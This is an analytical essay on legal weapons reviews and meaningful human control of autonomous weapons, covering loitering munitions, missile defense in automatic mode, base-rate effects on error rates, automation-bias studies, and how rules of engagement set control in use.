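Reviewers can learn most about the kind of target when the weapon is built to detect things that are always military. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon triggered by the signature of an enemy submarine; a merchant ship is unlikely to set it off. But a weapon built to detect utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The user has to understand the sensors well enough to know whether darkness, bad weather or enemy decoys will affect them that day.

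A soldier can go from lawful target to protected person within seconds, by surrendering or by being too badly wounded to fight. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, while others treat it as a request to talk. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not pose a significant risk of legal violations.

Information about civilians can go out of date quickly. A car traveling at 40 kilometers an hour would cross the longer side of the brigade commander's six-by-four-kilometer search area in nine minutes. An empty road at launch is therefore almost no evidence that the road will be empty an hour later, unless troops have closed it. The commander needs an estimate of how long the information will stay accurate, and should either keep the attack shorter than that or arrange for somebody to update the information.

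The military advantage of destroying a target also changes as the battle does. A tank column heading for a bridge matters less once the bridge is down. Users can sometimes count the advantage of several strikes together. The ICRC accepts that a force launching loitering munitions against radars as part of a larger attack on an air-defense network may judge each strike's advantage in light of the whole attack. If the strikes aren't connected in this way, the force has to justify each one separately. Reviewers can't know which of these situations a later commander will be in.

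Being able to stop the weapon depends partly on staffing. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula by the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for how many people it takes to run robots safely:

*N*ₕ = *N*ᵥ + *N*ₚ + 1

Here *N*ₕ is the number of people, *N*ᵥ the number of vehicles and *N*ₚ the number of payloads on them, with one more person as a safety officer. If the warhead counts as a payload, a single loitering munition needs three people and a group of twelve needs twenty-five. No law requires this ratio, and a munition that mostly flies itself may need fewer people. But the ratio suggests that one operator can give twelve munitions little supervision, even if each has a working abort command.

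The second premise therefore needs a small correction. It treats all the relevant facts as arising after the review, but some already exist by then, including how the sensors work, what limits the weapon accepts and how to switch it off. The argument still holds because a person needs everything on the list, and no review, however thorough, can show that the commander knew who was in the villages that morning. Even if every fact had been available in advance, a review couldn't show whether somebody considered those facts during the attack.

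### A missile-defense system left in automatic mode

Suppose the crew of a missile-defense system at an air base switches it to automatic at six in the morning and leaves it there until two in the afternoon. The system shoots down one missile at nine and two more at noon.

These interceptions count as attacks in law, because Additional Protocol I covers acts of violence against the adversary in defense as well as offense. When they begin is less clear. On one interpretation that Boulanin and colleagues describe, an attack begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. That would make three very short attacks, and a person might have no time to make a decision during any of them. Boulanin and colleagues instead say that an attack begins at activation, since from then on anything within range that fits the target profile is in direct danger. The ICRC agrees and treats each engagement as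 a separate attack, so it would count three attacks, all starting at six. The commander who ordered the watch would probably see a single action that ended when the crew switched the system off at two.

Treating activation as the start of an attack makes practical sense, because someone can still carry out the legal duties then. The ICRC also points to a 1996 protocol on landmines, which applies several of the usual rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine. But part of its reasoning is that people have to make the legal assessments, so the attack must begin while they still can. Someone who thinks the law only regulates effects could reject that reasoning.

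Nobody can deliberate over each missile, so the main human judgment is the decision to switch the system to automatic, based on the air traffic at six. By noon a civilian airliner may have strayed off course or friendly jets may be returning, and unless someone has checked again, the crew is still relying on the judgment made at six. According to the ICRC, information must be current up to the launch of an attack and, as far as feasible, during it, and instructions given in advance are not enough on their own. Leaving the system on is therefore also a decision, and an officer who checks the air traffic at eleven and deliberately keeps the system in automatic has exercised judgment again.

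Such checks are hard to keep up. After the US Patriot system was involved in two friendly-fire incidents in 2003, its commander asked how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A watch officer who can't stop a particular interception in time may still be able to switch the system off when the traffic changes, but only if they notice the change.

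Reviewers can establish more about this weapon than about most others. Incoming missiles are military by nature and carry no people, the launcher stays in one place, and engineers know its range. Ramos, who opposes autonomous weapons in close ground combat, thinks they may work in structured airspace. The review mainly lacks information about who will be flying nearby. Yet the Pentagon exempts many supervised defenses of this kind from its senior policy review, so that review often leaves out the weapons that reviewers could assess most fully.

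### A drone sent into an area nobody can see

Suppose the brigade commander sends the loitering munition into the six-by-four-kilometer area for ninety minutes to attack tracked armored vehicles. Jamming cuts the link soon after launch, so nobody can view the munition's sensor feed or call it back.

If the attack begins at activation, it ends when the munition strikes something or when its time runs out. The time limit depends on a device that reliably disables the munition after ninety minutes. Without one, the attack has no definite end, and the munition starts to resemble a landmine. The ICRC insists that an attack must be a finite event with defined limits, even when it consists of several strikes.

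The commander exercises most of the judgment by choosing the target type, area and time, even though the operator presses the launch button. Since the commander can't weigh each strike, they have to consider whether hitting any tracked armored vehicle, anywhere in the area and at any point in the ninety minutes, would be acceptable. Hitting a tank in an open field might be acceptable, but hitting it beside an occupied house in one of the two villages might not. If the answer changes from place to place, the commander has to cut the villages out of the area, shorten the attack or wait for better information. A commander who copies the limits from yesterday's order without working through these questions before launch has not exercised judgment, even if doing so would have produced the same order.

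The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful would, if taken literally, rule out any weapon that sometimes makes mistakes. But the ICRC also refers to reasonably foreseeable changes, and Boulanin and colleagues require "reasonable certainty". Both phrases suggest a standard that a careful commander could meet, though neither document specifies how much certainty is enough.

The knowledge may also be split between a commander who knows the ground and an operator who knows that the munition sometimes confuses tractors with tanks. Boulanin and colleagues warn that dividing up the roles can weaken control. For example, if reconnaissance at five o'clock shows that the villages are empty and the launch is at seven, somebody has to check whether they are still empty, but the commander and the operator may each assume that the other has done so.

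The same approach helps with the drone swarm that arrives to find its tank formation scattered. According to Just Security, letting the swarm search for single tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment behind the original choice of target, and it's unclear whether the commander would be responsible for unlawful strikes. Much depends on what the commander considered. If they thought only about a column on an open road, their judgment doesn't extend to a search through the surrounding farms. It might extend that far if they also assessed the farms and accepted strikes on single tanks there.

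Choosing this munition is also part of the judgment. According to the ICRC, using an autonomous weapon does not excuse a commander from precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. The brigade may also have drones that pilots steer through fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect. If those drones can reach the same tanks, the commander may be legally required to use them instead.

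## What design and test evidence can show about a later attack

A defender of reviews could accept that officials never know who was in the villages that morning and still think this is a weak objection to reviews. Engineers calculate what load a bridge can carry, test the steel and post a weight limit, and drivers rely on that work for decades without a new inspection before each crossing. If trained crews in a realistic trial spotted a civilian truck and called off the munition 57 times out of 60, that seems a good reason to expect the next trained crew to do the same.

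The comparison with the bridge is partly right. Reviewers can establish some things for every future attack with a weapon, but others only for attacks that resemble the tests.

### What reviewers can settle in advance

Reviewers can draw their firmest conclusions about a later attack when they find that the weapon lacks something human control requires. They can draw these conclusions years ahead, without knowing anything about the attack itself. Suppose a munition hits its target four seconds after selecting it. In tests, the fastest operator takes three seconds to recognize a mistake, and the radio link takes two more to carry the abort command. No operator, however attentive, could then stop the munition in time in any attack. Similarly, if the control station cannot show the target area and the crew has no other view of it, nobody there can judge what the munition is about to hit.

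Boulanin (2015), in *Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy*, lists several conditions that tests can check: whether trained operators understand the weapon, whether it gives them traceable feedback on its status, and whether they can switch functions off or override its decisions. If any of these is missing, operators cannot supervise the weapon effectively during an attack.

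Critics of reviews tend to undervalue finding such a gap. When officials send back a control station because it has no map, they prevent later attacks in which an operator would have had to guess without one.

Some limits hold whether or not anyone is paying attention. A munition whose battery lasts 110 minutes cannot strike more than two hours after launch. If engineers add a timer that disables the warhead after a period the commander sets, and testers try hard to defeat it and fail, reviewers can be fairly confident that the munition will not strike after that period in later use. The timer also limits how old the information behind a strike can be. If reconnaissance is an hour old at launch and the timer is set for ninety minutes, the reconnaissance will be at most two and a half hours old when the munition strikes.

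A boundary on a map gives less assurance, because it depends on the munition's position being measured correctly. An enemy who fakes satellite navigation signals could cause the munition to leave the area, so reviewers need to see the boundary tested under such interference. Even a boundary that works perfectly only keeps the munition inside the area the commander chose, which may contain villages.

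Tests can also estimate how often the weapon makes mistakes. Boulanin notes that a weapon might recognize a lawful target 30, 80 or 100 percent of the time, and that nobody can set one acceptable rate for all weapons. The acceptable rate depends on the intended use, the type of target, the expected effect and the surroundings.

These figures are hard to get. Testers have to examine the sensors and the software separately and then the whole system together, and its performance may depend on satellites or ground radars that can also fail. The software can run to millions of lines. Boulanin wrote in 2015 that nobody had yet found a reliable method for testing weapons with advanced autonomy. According to a US Air Force report Boulanin cited, the lack of such methods prevented certification of all but fairly low levels of autonomy. Boulanin suggested computer simulation as a supplement. It lets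 testers run many more scenarios than they could fly, but it can mislead them if the model leaves something out. Better methods would narrow the uncertainty about error rates, but a more basic difficulty would remain even if testers measured those rates perfectly.

### One munition in two places

In a hypothetical example, a munition attacks 95% of the tanks it scans and 1% of the civilian vehicles. Testers know both rates exactly, and officials have approved the weapon based on them. One commander uses it against a tank column on open ground, with a few civilian vehicles nearby. Another uses it in a farming valley where two tanks are hiding among ordinary traffic. Each launches enough munitions to scan every vehicle in the area exactly once.

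| | Open ground | Farming valley |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 40 | 2 |
| Civilian vehicles | 10 | 400 |
| Expected attacks on tanks | 38 | 1.9 |
| Expected attacks on civilian vehicles | 0.1 | 4 |
| Share of expected attacks that fall on tanks | 99.7% | 32% |
| Chance of attacking at least one civilian vehicle | about 10% | about 98% |

Write *h* for the rate at which the munition attacks tanks, *f* for the rate at which it attacks civilian vehicles, and *T* and *C* for the numbers of each that it meets. The share of expected attacks that fall on tanks is

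*hT* / (*hT* + *fC*)

The last row of the table also assumes that the munition's mistakes are independent, so the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*C*.

It helps to look at the number of expected attacks on tanks for each one on a civilian vehicle:

*hT* / *fC* = (*h* / *f*) × (*T* / *C*)

The ratio *h*/*f* comes from the tests and is 95 in both places. The ratio *T*/*C* depends on the place and the day, and is 4 on the open ground and 0.005 in the valley. For each civilian vehicle it attacks, the munition is therefore expected to attack 380 tanks on the open ground but fewer than half a tank in the valley. Once there are more than 95 civilian vehicles for every tank, most expected attacks are on civilian vehicles. Screening for a rare disease has the same problem, because even an accurate test then produces mostly false alarms.

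A single munition that dives at its first match would do about as badly, hitting a tank about 36% of the time if it met the valley's vehicles in random order.

The approval file is the same for both commanders. Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writes that meaningful human control requires operators to know that a system is reliable and that it suits the context. Tests can show that it is reliable, but to know whether it suits the context, somebody has to find out roughly how many vehicles of each kind are driving around the valley. A commander who knew those numbers would struggle to justify the launch, while one who knew only that the munition had a 1% error rate might go ahead in good faith.

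The example depends on two assumptions, and relaxing them makes the expected results in the valley worse. The first is that the munitions encounter each vehicle only once. If they circle and pass over every vehicle a second time, and their mistakes on each pass are independent, expected attacks on tanks rise only from 1.9 to 2.0, while expected attacks on civilian vehicles nearly double, to about 8.

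The other assumption is that the error rates are the same in both places. Suppose the 1% is an average. In the trials, 5% of the civilian vehicles were tractors, and the munition attacked a fifth of those but never attacked a car. If half the valley's civilian vehicles are tractors, the error rate there is 10%, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 4 to 40, even though the munition is working exactly as it did in the trials. According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency made the general point at a meeting in Geneva that an autonomous system works within its "design space" and soon becomes unpredictable outside it.

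Reviewers could respond by approving the munition only for places with few civilian vehicles. That would be a sensible use of the test results, but someone would still have to count the vehicles before each launch.

### What a clean test record proves

Testers never know a rate like 1% exactly. Suppose the munition meets 300 civilian vehicles in trials and attacks none of them. An official might take this to mean that it doesn't attack civilian vehicles. But a munition with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 independent trials without a mistake, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. The usual 95% upper bound is the error rate, *p*, at which a clean run would be just that unlikely:

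(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

The true rate may be much lower, but the trials don't give strong grounds for excluding anything below about 1%. So a munition with a perfect record over 300 trials could still be the one in the example, with four expected attacks on civilian vehicles in the valley. Testers would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to bring the bound down to 0.1%. Boulanin quotes two specialists, Backstrom and Henderson, who say more generally that no single pass-or-fail test can establish reliability and that any figure for it is "subject to statistical confidence bounds".

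The calculation also requires the trials to be independent, which is hard to achieve. Ten passes over the same parked truck in the same light are hardly ten independent trials. If the munition always treats a given truck the same way, 300 passes over 30 trucks count as only 30 trials, and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%.

Even with 300 different trucks, the bound applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Error-free runs over dry steppe in summer do not provide a bound for the same steppe under snow, or for an enemy who has learned to park tanks under farm sheeting. After a software update, testers may also have to restart their count of error-free runs.

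### Testing the people

An attentive operator could greatly change the result in the valley. If the operator stopped 80% of the attacks on civilian vehicles and none of those on tanks, the expected number of attacks on civilian vehicles would fall from 4 to 0.8, and the share of all attacks directed at tanks would rise from 32% to 70%. Reviewers therefore want error rates for operators as well as munitions.

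Most recent experiments involve software that advises a person on targets, rather than weapons that engage on their own. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software. The experiments are still relevant because someone who supervises an autonomous weapon also has to notice when a machine is wrong. Researchers look for automation bias, which is relying too much on a machine's output, and algorithm aversion, which is rejecting it too readily.

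Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. (Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 directive to reporters.) They compared the cadets with 702 young people with some university education, from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022. Each participant had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The researchers then gave the participant advice that they said came from either an AI or a human analyst, and the participant could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

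In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. The cadets were harder to mislead, perhaps because of their training, though the researchers say they can't prove the cause.

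Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds. They counted anyone who received correct advice and didn't switch answers as rejecting it. Judging by the number of rounds, this appears to include many people whose first answer was already right, so the figure is weaker evidence of distrust than it sounds.

The researchers also found that cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, compared with 4.6% when told it was still undergoing testing. The advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as tested, although it is reasonable to give a tested adviser more weight. Similarly, a crew told that their munition has passed a demanding review may be slower to challenge it, so approval could slightly weaken the supervision that officials expected when they gave it.

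A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real targeting system. Co-author Shereshevsky writes in an essay, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially if they expected heavy civilian harm. The difference disappeared when they received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations also led people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. These results count against the common fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, though Shereshevsky cautions that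 this is a single study with clear limitations. A greater willingness to refuse a machine's recommendations also does not show that people refused the right strikes.

Australian researchers more closely reproduced the situation of someone watching a live feed. For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers in 2024 to act as remote gunners protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 short video clips and decided whether to shoot a person who appeared. Some clips had AI-style labels, some of them wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference, though with a sample this small, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. Trainees decided correctly 77.6% of the time with clear video and 69.4% with a darker, blurred version.

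In one set of clips, the person produced either a rifle or an unusually shaped camera. With clear video, the researchers' model estimated a 93.7% chance of a correct decision for the rifle and 32.1% for the camera, where the correct decision was to hold fire. In the other set, the chance was 86.4% when the person produced an ordinary phone instead of a gun. The two sets differed in other ways too, so the camera may not explain the whole gap. But a reviewer who had seen only the clips with phones would have rated these gunners much more highly. Test results for people depend on the choice of props, just as results for the munition depend on the number of tractors.

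An older study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found far more deference in a simulated drone task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. They then saw one of the images again without its mark and had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, laboratory participants reversed their answer 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%. Online participants reversed theirs 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%.

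These findings conflict less than they seem to. In the Australian clips and the easier West Point rounds, people could check the machine's claim by looking. Holbrook's participants could check the robot's claim only against an uncertain memory, and those who deferred to it had been less confident initially. The participants were also students and members of the public, doing a task that Holbrook and colleagues say bears no resemblance to military procedure. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* that the Australian trainees ignored the labels because they trusted their own sight and because the researchers had warned them that labels could be wrong.

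If that explanation is right, reviewers should ask whether an operator can check the munition's choice independently in the time available. An operator looking at a sharp picture of a tractor is like the Australian trainees, but the same operator looking at a grainy thermal image of a warm rectangle is closer to Holbrook's participants. Reviewers can have operators tested with both kinds of image.

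### Time pressure and the move to combat

The experiments provide little evidence about time pressure itself. Kahn and colleagues varied the time limit but also hid parts of the aircraft in some rounds, and Holbrook's participants could take as long as they liked over the final image. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, cites one earlier paper that found more reliance on automation under time limits and another that found less, and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Reviewers therefore can't apply a general rule and need to time their own crews with their own weapon. They need to do this at more than one workload, because a catch rate from a trial with one munition per operator is a poor guide to the rate with twelve. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (2025) reports a similar test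 on a small scale, which estimated how often people correctly and wrongly classified objects as hostile at each level of workload.

Realistic trials with trained crews may give more reassuring results than many laboratory studies. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the few that did find it among such experts had much weaker evidence of it. People who answer questions online for small payments have little reason to check a machine carefully.

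Other differences between trials and combat make supervision harder. In the West Point experiment, the advice was wrong about half the time, so cadets had good reason to stay alert. People watch a reliable machine less closely, and an operator whose munition misjudges one civilian vehicle in a hundred may see dozens of correct decisions before the first wrong one. Testers cannot easily reproduce this, because they would need about 30,000 encounters with civilian vehicles to see how crews handle 300 wrong selections at that rate. The practical alternative is to plant mistakes more often, which keeps crews more alert than they would be in the field.

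The West Point experiment also tested only whether people followed bad advice, not whether they would step in without a prompt from the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Failing to step in matters more for someone supervising an autonomous weapon, because the operator receives no request for permission and has to notice the bus, possibly in the eightieth minute of watching empty fields.

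By then the operator may also be short of sleep. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes a study of people looking for undersea threats with and without automatic cues. Fatigue made participants more confident in their false alarms. A tired operator may therefore be surer of a mistaken identification than a rested operator would be. Range trials can include a night without sleep, but officials would have to ask for it.

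Enemies adapt to a weapon's operators as well as to its sensors. *Applications of human-machine collaborative decision-making*, a review of research, warns that adversaries may deliberately manipulate information to exploit automation bias, and that feedback in military operations is slow. A crew in a trial can learn the same afternoon that it let the munition strike a tractor, but a crew fighting in a valley where signals are jammed may never find out, and may therefore keep trusting the munition as before.

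Testers can reproduce some of the stress of real operations. Breaking Defense (2026) described a US Air Force experiment in planning operations, whose organizers put operators under time pressure so that they weren't just waiting for a problem to solve. But the experiment also gave one AI tool an artificial advantage. The tool produced plans that were 97% viable after its developers had cleaned up the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form it could use. A reviewer who saw only the 97% figure would not know how much it depended on preparation that a unit at war might not have time to do.

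### What reviewers can conclude about a single attack

Reviewers can rule out some events in later attacks. If crews can't see the target area by any means, or if an abort command always arrives too late, nobody can judge the final engagement and stop it. A reliable timer that disables the weapon after two hours can rule out a strike in the third. These findings hold for every attack with the same equipment, even years after the trials.

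Other findings show only what will probably happen in a later attack. If crews understood the munition's status in tests, later crews with the same training probably will too. If test crews caught most planted mistakes while watching one munition on a clear display, a later crew will probably catch an obvious mistake under similar conditions. The probability falls as conditions differ more from those in the tests, and reviewers usually can't calculate by how much because they don't know what the later conditions will be.

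Approval alone is weak evidence of human control in a given attack, so the four-premise argument's conclusion that it is *not evidence* is worded slightly too strongly. Similarly, a driving license makes it more likely that the driver in a particular crash knew how to drive, but it is not proof that the driver was looking at the road. The bridge comparison fails because someone has to supervise a munition again in every attack, while a bridge can carry its load without anyone's attention.

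The design and test record does not show how many civilian vehicles were in the valley, whether the commander asked about them, or whether the operator was awake when the munition dived.

The results of an attack may not show these things either. On the open ground, 99.7% of the expected attacks are on tanks, even if the commander never checked what else was on the road. The next day, the same commander could send the same munition into the valley, again without checking. Devitt distinguishes a justified belief from one that is true by luck, and argues that protecting civilians should not depend on luck.

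## How commanders' orders and rules of engagement set control in use

Whether a commander checks the valley before launching depends partly on whether someone has ordered commanders to check. The argument's third premise is that orders determine what control people have over a weapon in use, and that the reviewers neither write nor enforce them.

### How rules of engagement are made

In the United States, the Secretary of Defense approves the Standing Rules of Engagement, which govern American forces abroad unless more specific rules apply. For a particular operation, commanders can request supplemental measures, which grant or withhold specific powers, such as the use of a certain weapon. The Secretary must approve some of these measures, and a combatant commander can approve others. Officers lower in the chain of command may tighten the rules but not loosen them. In NATO operations, the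 member governments jointly approve the rules, and each may then impose tighter limits on its own troops.

Australia has published an outline of the whole sequence, which *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) summarizes in five stages. Legal weapons reviews belong to the second stage, along with testing and training. In the next two stages, the government gives strategic guidance and decides whether to deploy forces. Rules of engagement, targeting directives and operating parameters belong to the fifth stage, the decision to use the weapon.

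The unclassified part of the American rules of engagement, in the 2005 edition, lets commanders use any weapon available to them unless a rule restricts it or reserves it for higher approval. So once the Army has fielded the loitering munition, the rules let a brigade commander have it search alone unless someone adds a rule forbidding that.

Commanders can change orders quickly without changing the weapons. In July 2009, General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, issued a directive limiting air strikes on houses and other places where civilians were likely to be. General David Petraeus, who took over the following summer, revised the directive in August 2010 and barred lower commanders from adding restrictions without his approval. The aircraft and bombs stayed much the same, and neither directive required a new weapons review.

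Rules of engagement are easy to confuse with the other limits on an attack.

| Kind of limit | Who sets it | Who can change it | Example for the munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of targeting | States, through treaties and custom | No commander | No strikes on ambulances, even tracked and armored ones |
| Rules of engagement | Political leaders and senior commanders | Whoever issued them, or a higher authority; lower levels can usually only tighten them | Only a brigade commander or above may order a search without an operator |
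| Control measures | The commander of the operation | That commander, within the rules of engagement | Six kilometers by four, for ninety minutes |
| Operating limits | Designers | Engineers, by changing the hardware or software | The battery lasts 110 minutes |

A strike on a lone tank in the 95th minute could be lawful and within the munition's battery life but break the brigade's order. Conversely, a munition can stay within every control measure and still hit an ambulance.

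### The control measures for one attack

At its simplest, the brigade commander's order allows the munition to attack tracked armored vehicles within a marked area for ninety minutes. The order must be developed further before it can control the attack.

The commander can choose only among the target profiles in the software. If there is a profile for tracked armored vehicles but none that leaves out tracked ambulances, the commander can't exclude them by wording the order more carefully, so somebody has to find out whether any are working in the area.

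The boundary depends on test results. Suppose the munition can misjudge its position by up to 200 meters, and its warhead can injure people 50 meters away. To protect people outside the area, the staff have to move the boundary in by 250 meters on every side. They also need a 250-meter margin around the two villages, each of which is a circle about 800 meters across. The usable area in square kilometers is then

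(6 − 0.5) × (4 − 0.5) − 2 × π × 0.65² ≈ 16.6

That is about 70% of the original 24. A staff that doesn't know the 200-meter figure, or that fake satellite signals could make it worse, will draw the boundary in the wrong place.

A late launch can let a munition keep searching after the intended time window. Suppose reconnaissance supports an attack between 7:00 and 8:30, but the crew launches at 7:40. A timer set for ninety minutes after launch lets the munition search until 9:10. An order that ends the attack at 8:30 prevents this if the crew resets the timer to fifty minutes.

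The rules of engagement usually set the lowest rank that may approve an attack. Giving this authority to a company commander puts the decision closer to someone who can see the ground, but a company commander has less staff and may know less about how the munition fails. With an autonomous weapon, whoever holds this authority approves a class of possible strikes.

The order must also set the level of supervision. The commander might require an operator to confirm each target while the link works, or only to watch and intervene. The order also sets whether the munition returns, disables itself or keeps searching if the link drops. This may be the most important setting in the order, because if the munition keeps searching, jamming removes the supervision without stopping the attack.

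Staff officers then estimate the civilian harm. The usual methods start from a known aim point, but this munition has none until it selects a target. Averaging the expected harm over the area can mislead. Suppose one in twenty of the places where the munition might strike a tank is beside an occupied house, and the rest are in empty fields. If the staff expect a strike beside the house to kill six civilians, the average is 0.3 deaths per strike. If the rules require staff to refer any strike with more than one expected death to a general, the average is well below that limit, but a strike beside the house is far above it. The commander should exclude such places from the attack area rather than rely on the average.

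When a strike would exceed such a limit, the decision may pass to someone else, who can still approve it. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for strikes that they expected to kill more than thirty civilians. The New York Times reported in July 2003 that commanders had proposed more than fifty such strikes and received approval for all of them.

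A legal adviser may review the plan before the commander decides. Additional Protocol I requires states to make such advisers available to commanders when necessary. The adviser knows the rules of engagement but may never have seen the weapons review, and so may not know that the reviewers expected the weapon to be used on open steppe.

Finally, the order should list the reasons to stop the attack, such as civilian traffic on the road, friendly troops entering the area or news of a ceasefire. To stop it for any of these reasons, someone must get a message to the munition. If jamming cuts the link, only limits built into the munition beforehand, such as the timer and the boundary, can end the attack.

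### How reviewers' assumptions reach a unit

Reviewers' assumptions reach the brigade through the concept of employment, then through the manuals and tactics that the service bases on that concept, and finally through training courses. Reviewers don't usually brief the brigade themselves.

Each step restates the review's conditions more briefly, and a condition can change along the way. Suppose the reviewers accepted the munition's error rate because they expected it to meet fewer civilian vehicles than tanks. That condition might become "areas of low civilian traffic" in the concept of employment, "avoid populated areas" in the manual, and "don't use it in towns" in the operators' course. Each version is sensible advice, but the farming valley with 400 civilian vehicles and two tanks isn't a town, so an operator who remembers the course perfectly could still launch there.

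Some members of Congress seem to worry that weapons may arrive before anyone has written the first document in this chain. The U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a version of the annual defense bill, would stop the Navy from accepting an uncrewed surface vessel until the Navy's or Marine Corps's service chief has developed concepts of operation and employment. But a concept for a single function is enough, so the Navy could satisfy this provision with a concept for carrying supplies and later use the same vessel for strikes.

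Even a complete concept of employment can stop matching how a unit fights. If a brigade takes the munition to a new theater, the tractors, weather and traffic may differ from those in the trials. Widening the target list from tracked vehicles to military trucks may take only a few taps on a menu, but it makes confusion with civilian vehicles much more likely. Either change could require a new approval under the directive, but someone in the brigade or the Army has to recognize that the change is substantial and report it, possibly in the middle of an offensive.

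Giving one operator more munitions is easier to overlook, since the directive doesn't list it as a change that needs approval. Suppose an operator watches twelve munitions by looking at each screen for five seconds in turn, so that each screen gets one look a minute. If a munition takes ten seconds from selecting a target to hitting it, the chance that the operator sees any part of the engagement is

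(10 + 5) / 60 = 25%

Unless an alarm drew the operator's attention, three-quarters of the engagements would begin and end while the operator was looking at other screens. An operator with the same display, training and abort command, but only one munition and nothing else to do, could watch every engagement from the start.

Reviewers may have accepted a weapon with a mediocre sensor because they expected an operator to be watching. A broken data link can remove that supervision without anyone deciding to change how the weapon is used. If the enemy jams the link on four flights out of five, a brigade is mostly using an unsupervised weapon, although its orders are still written for a supervised one.

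### What binds a commander to those assumptions

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 applies to combatant commands as well as to the offices that buy weapons, and it covers how weapons are used as well as how they are designed. Combatant commanders must therefore ensure that their forces use a weapon consistently with its testing, training and approval.

This duty has practical weaknesses. It falls on a very senior officer, who has to turn it into orders and may be several levels above the brigade. The word "consistently" also leaves room for argument about whether farmland is similar enough to steppe. A brigade cannot obey a condition that was in the concept of employment but was left out of the training course. The officials who approved the weapon have no routine part in checking the orders for an attack.

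The commander draws the boundary within which an autonomous weapon is used, and could draw it around a whole province. Senator Gallego therefore overstated what the review does when he wrote in June that the directive's procedures ensure these weapons are "geographically delimited in use".

The third premise is therefore mostly right, with two corrections. Orders set control only within what the weapon allows, since no order can give an operator time to abort if the munition always strikes before they could act. Reviewers also have some influence over later orders, because they assess the concept of employment and combatant commanders have to respect the approval. But reviewers don't enforce the approval during an attack. That is a choice about how to organize the department, since the Secretary of Defense is in charge of both the officials who approve weapons and the commanders who use them,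 and could write a reviewer's condition into the rules of engagement.

### Should commanders decide?

Defenders of this division of labor argue that the commander knows things officials in Washington don't, such as whether the two villages are empty. The enemy also adapts, and if tank crews start hiding under farm sheeting, a brigade that needs permission to change its tactics may lose people while it waits. Devitt cites the 1982 battle of Goose Green in the Falklands, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster because it left too little room to adapt.

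Commanders at every level remain personally accountable for meeting their obligations, according to Small Wars Journal's (2026) summary of the White House's June memorandum. An official who could dictate the terms of an attack without answering for the result would weaken that accountability.

The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof offers a broader defense in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), arguing that people should look for human control across the whole military targeting process and not only at the moment when someone fires. A pilot who drops a satellite-guided bomb through cloud may never see the target. Other people have already identified it, estimated the civilian harm, chosen the bomb and approved the strike. On this view, an autonomous munition launched after careful planning might be under more human control than a rifle fired by a frightened soldier.

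Ekelhof is right that looking only at the operator misses much of the control people have. But planning provides that control only if the planners exercise judgment, and software is taking over some of their work. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the US military used many AI tools to plan strikes in the war with Iran. He said conventional planning involves many people with different expertise who check one another, while it is almost impossible to understand how an AI tool reached its decision. If a tired officer accepts whatever target type, area and time window the software proposes, human planning also becomes a formality.

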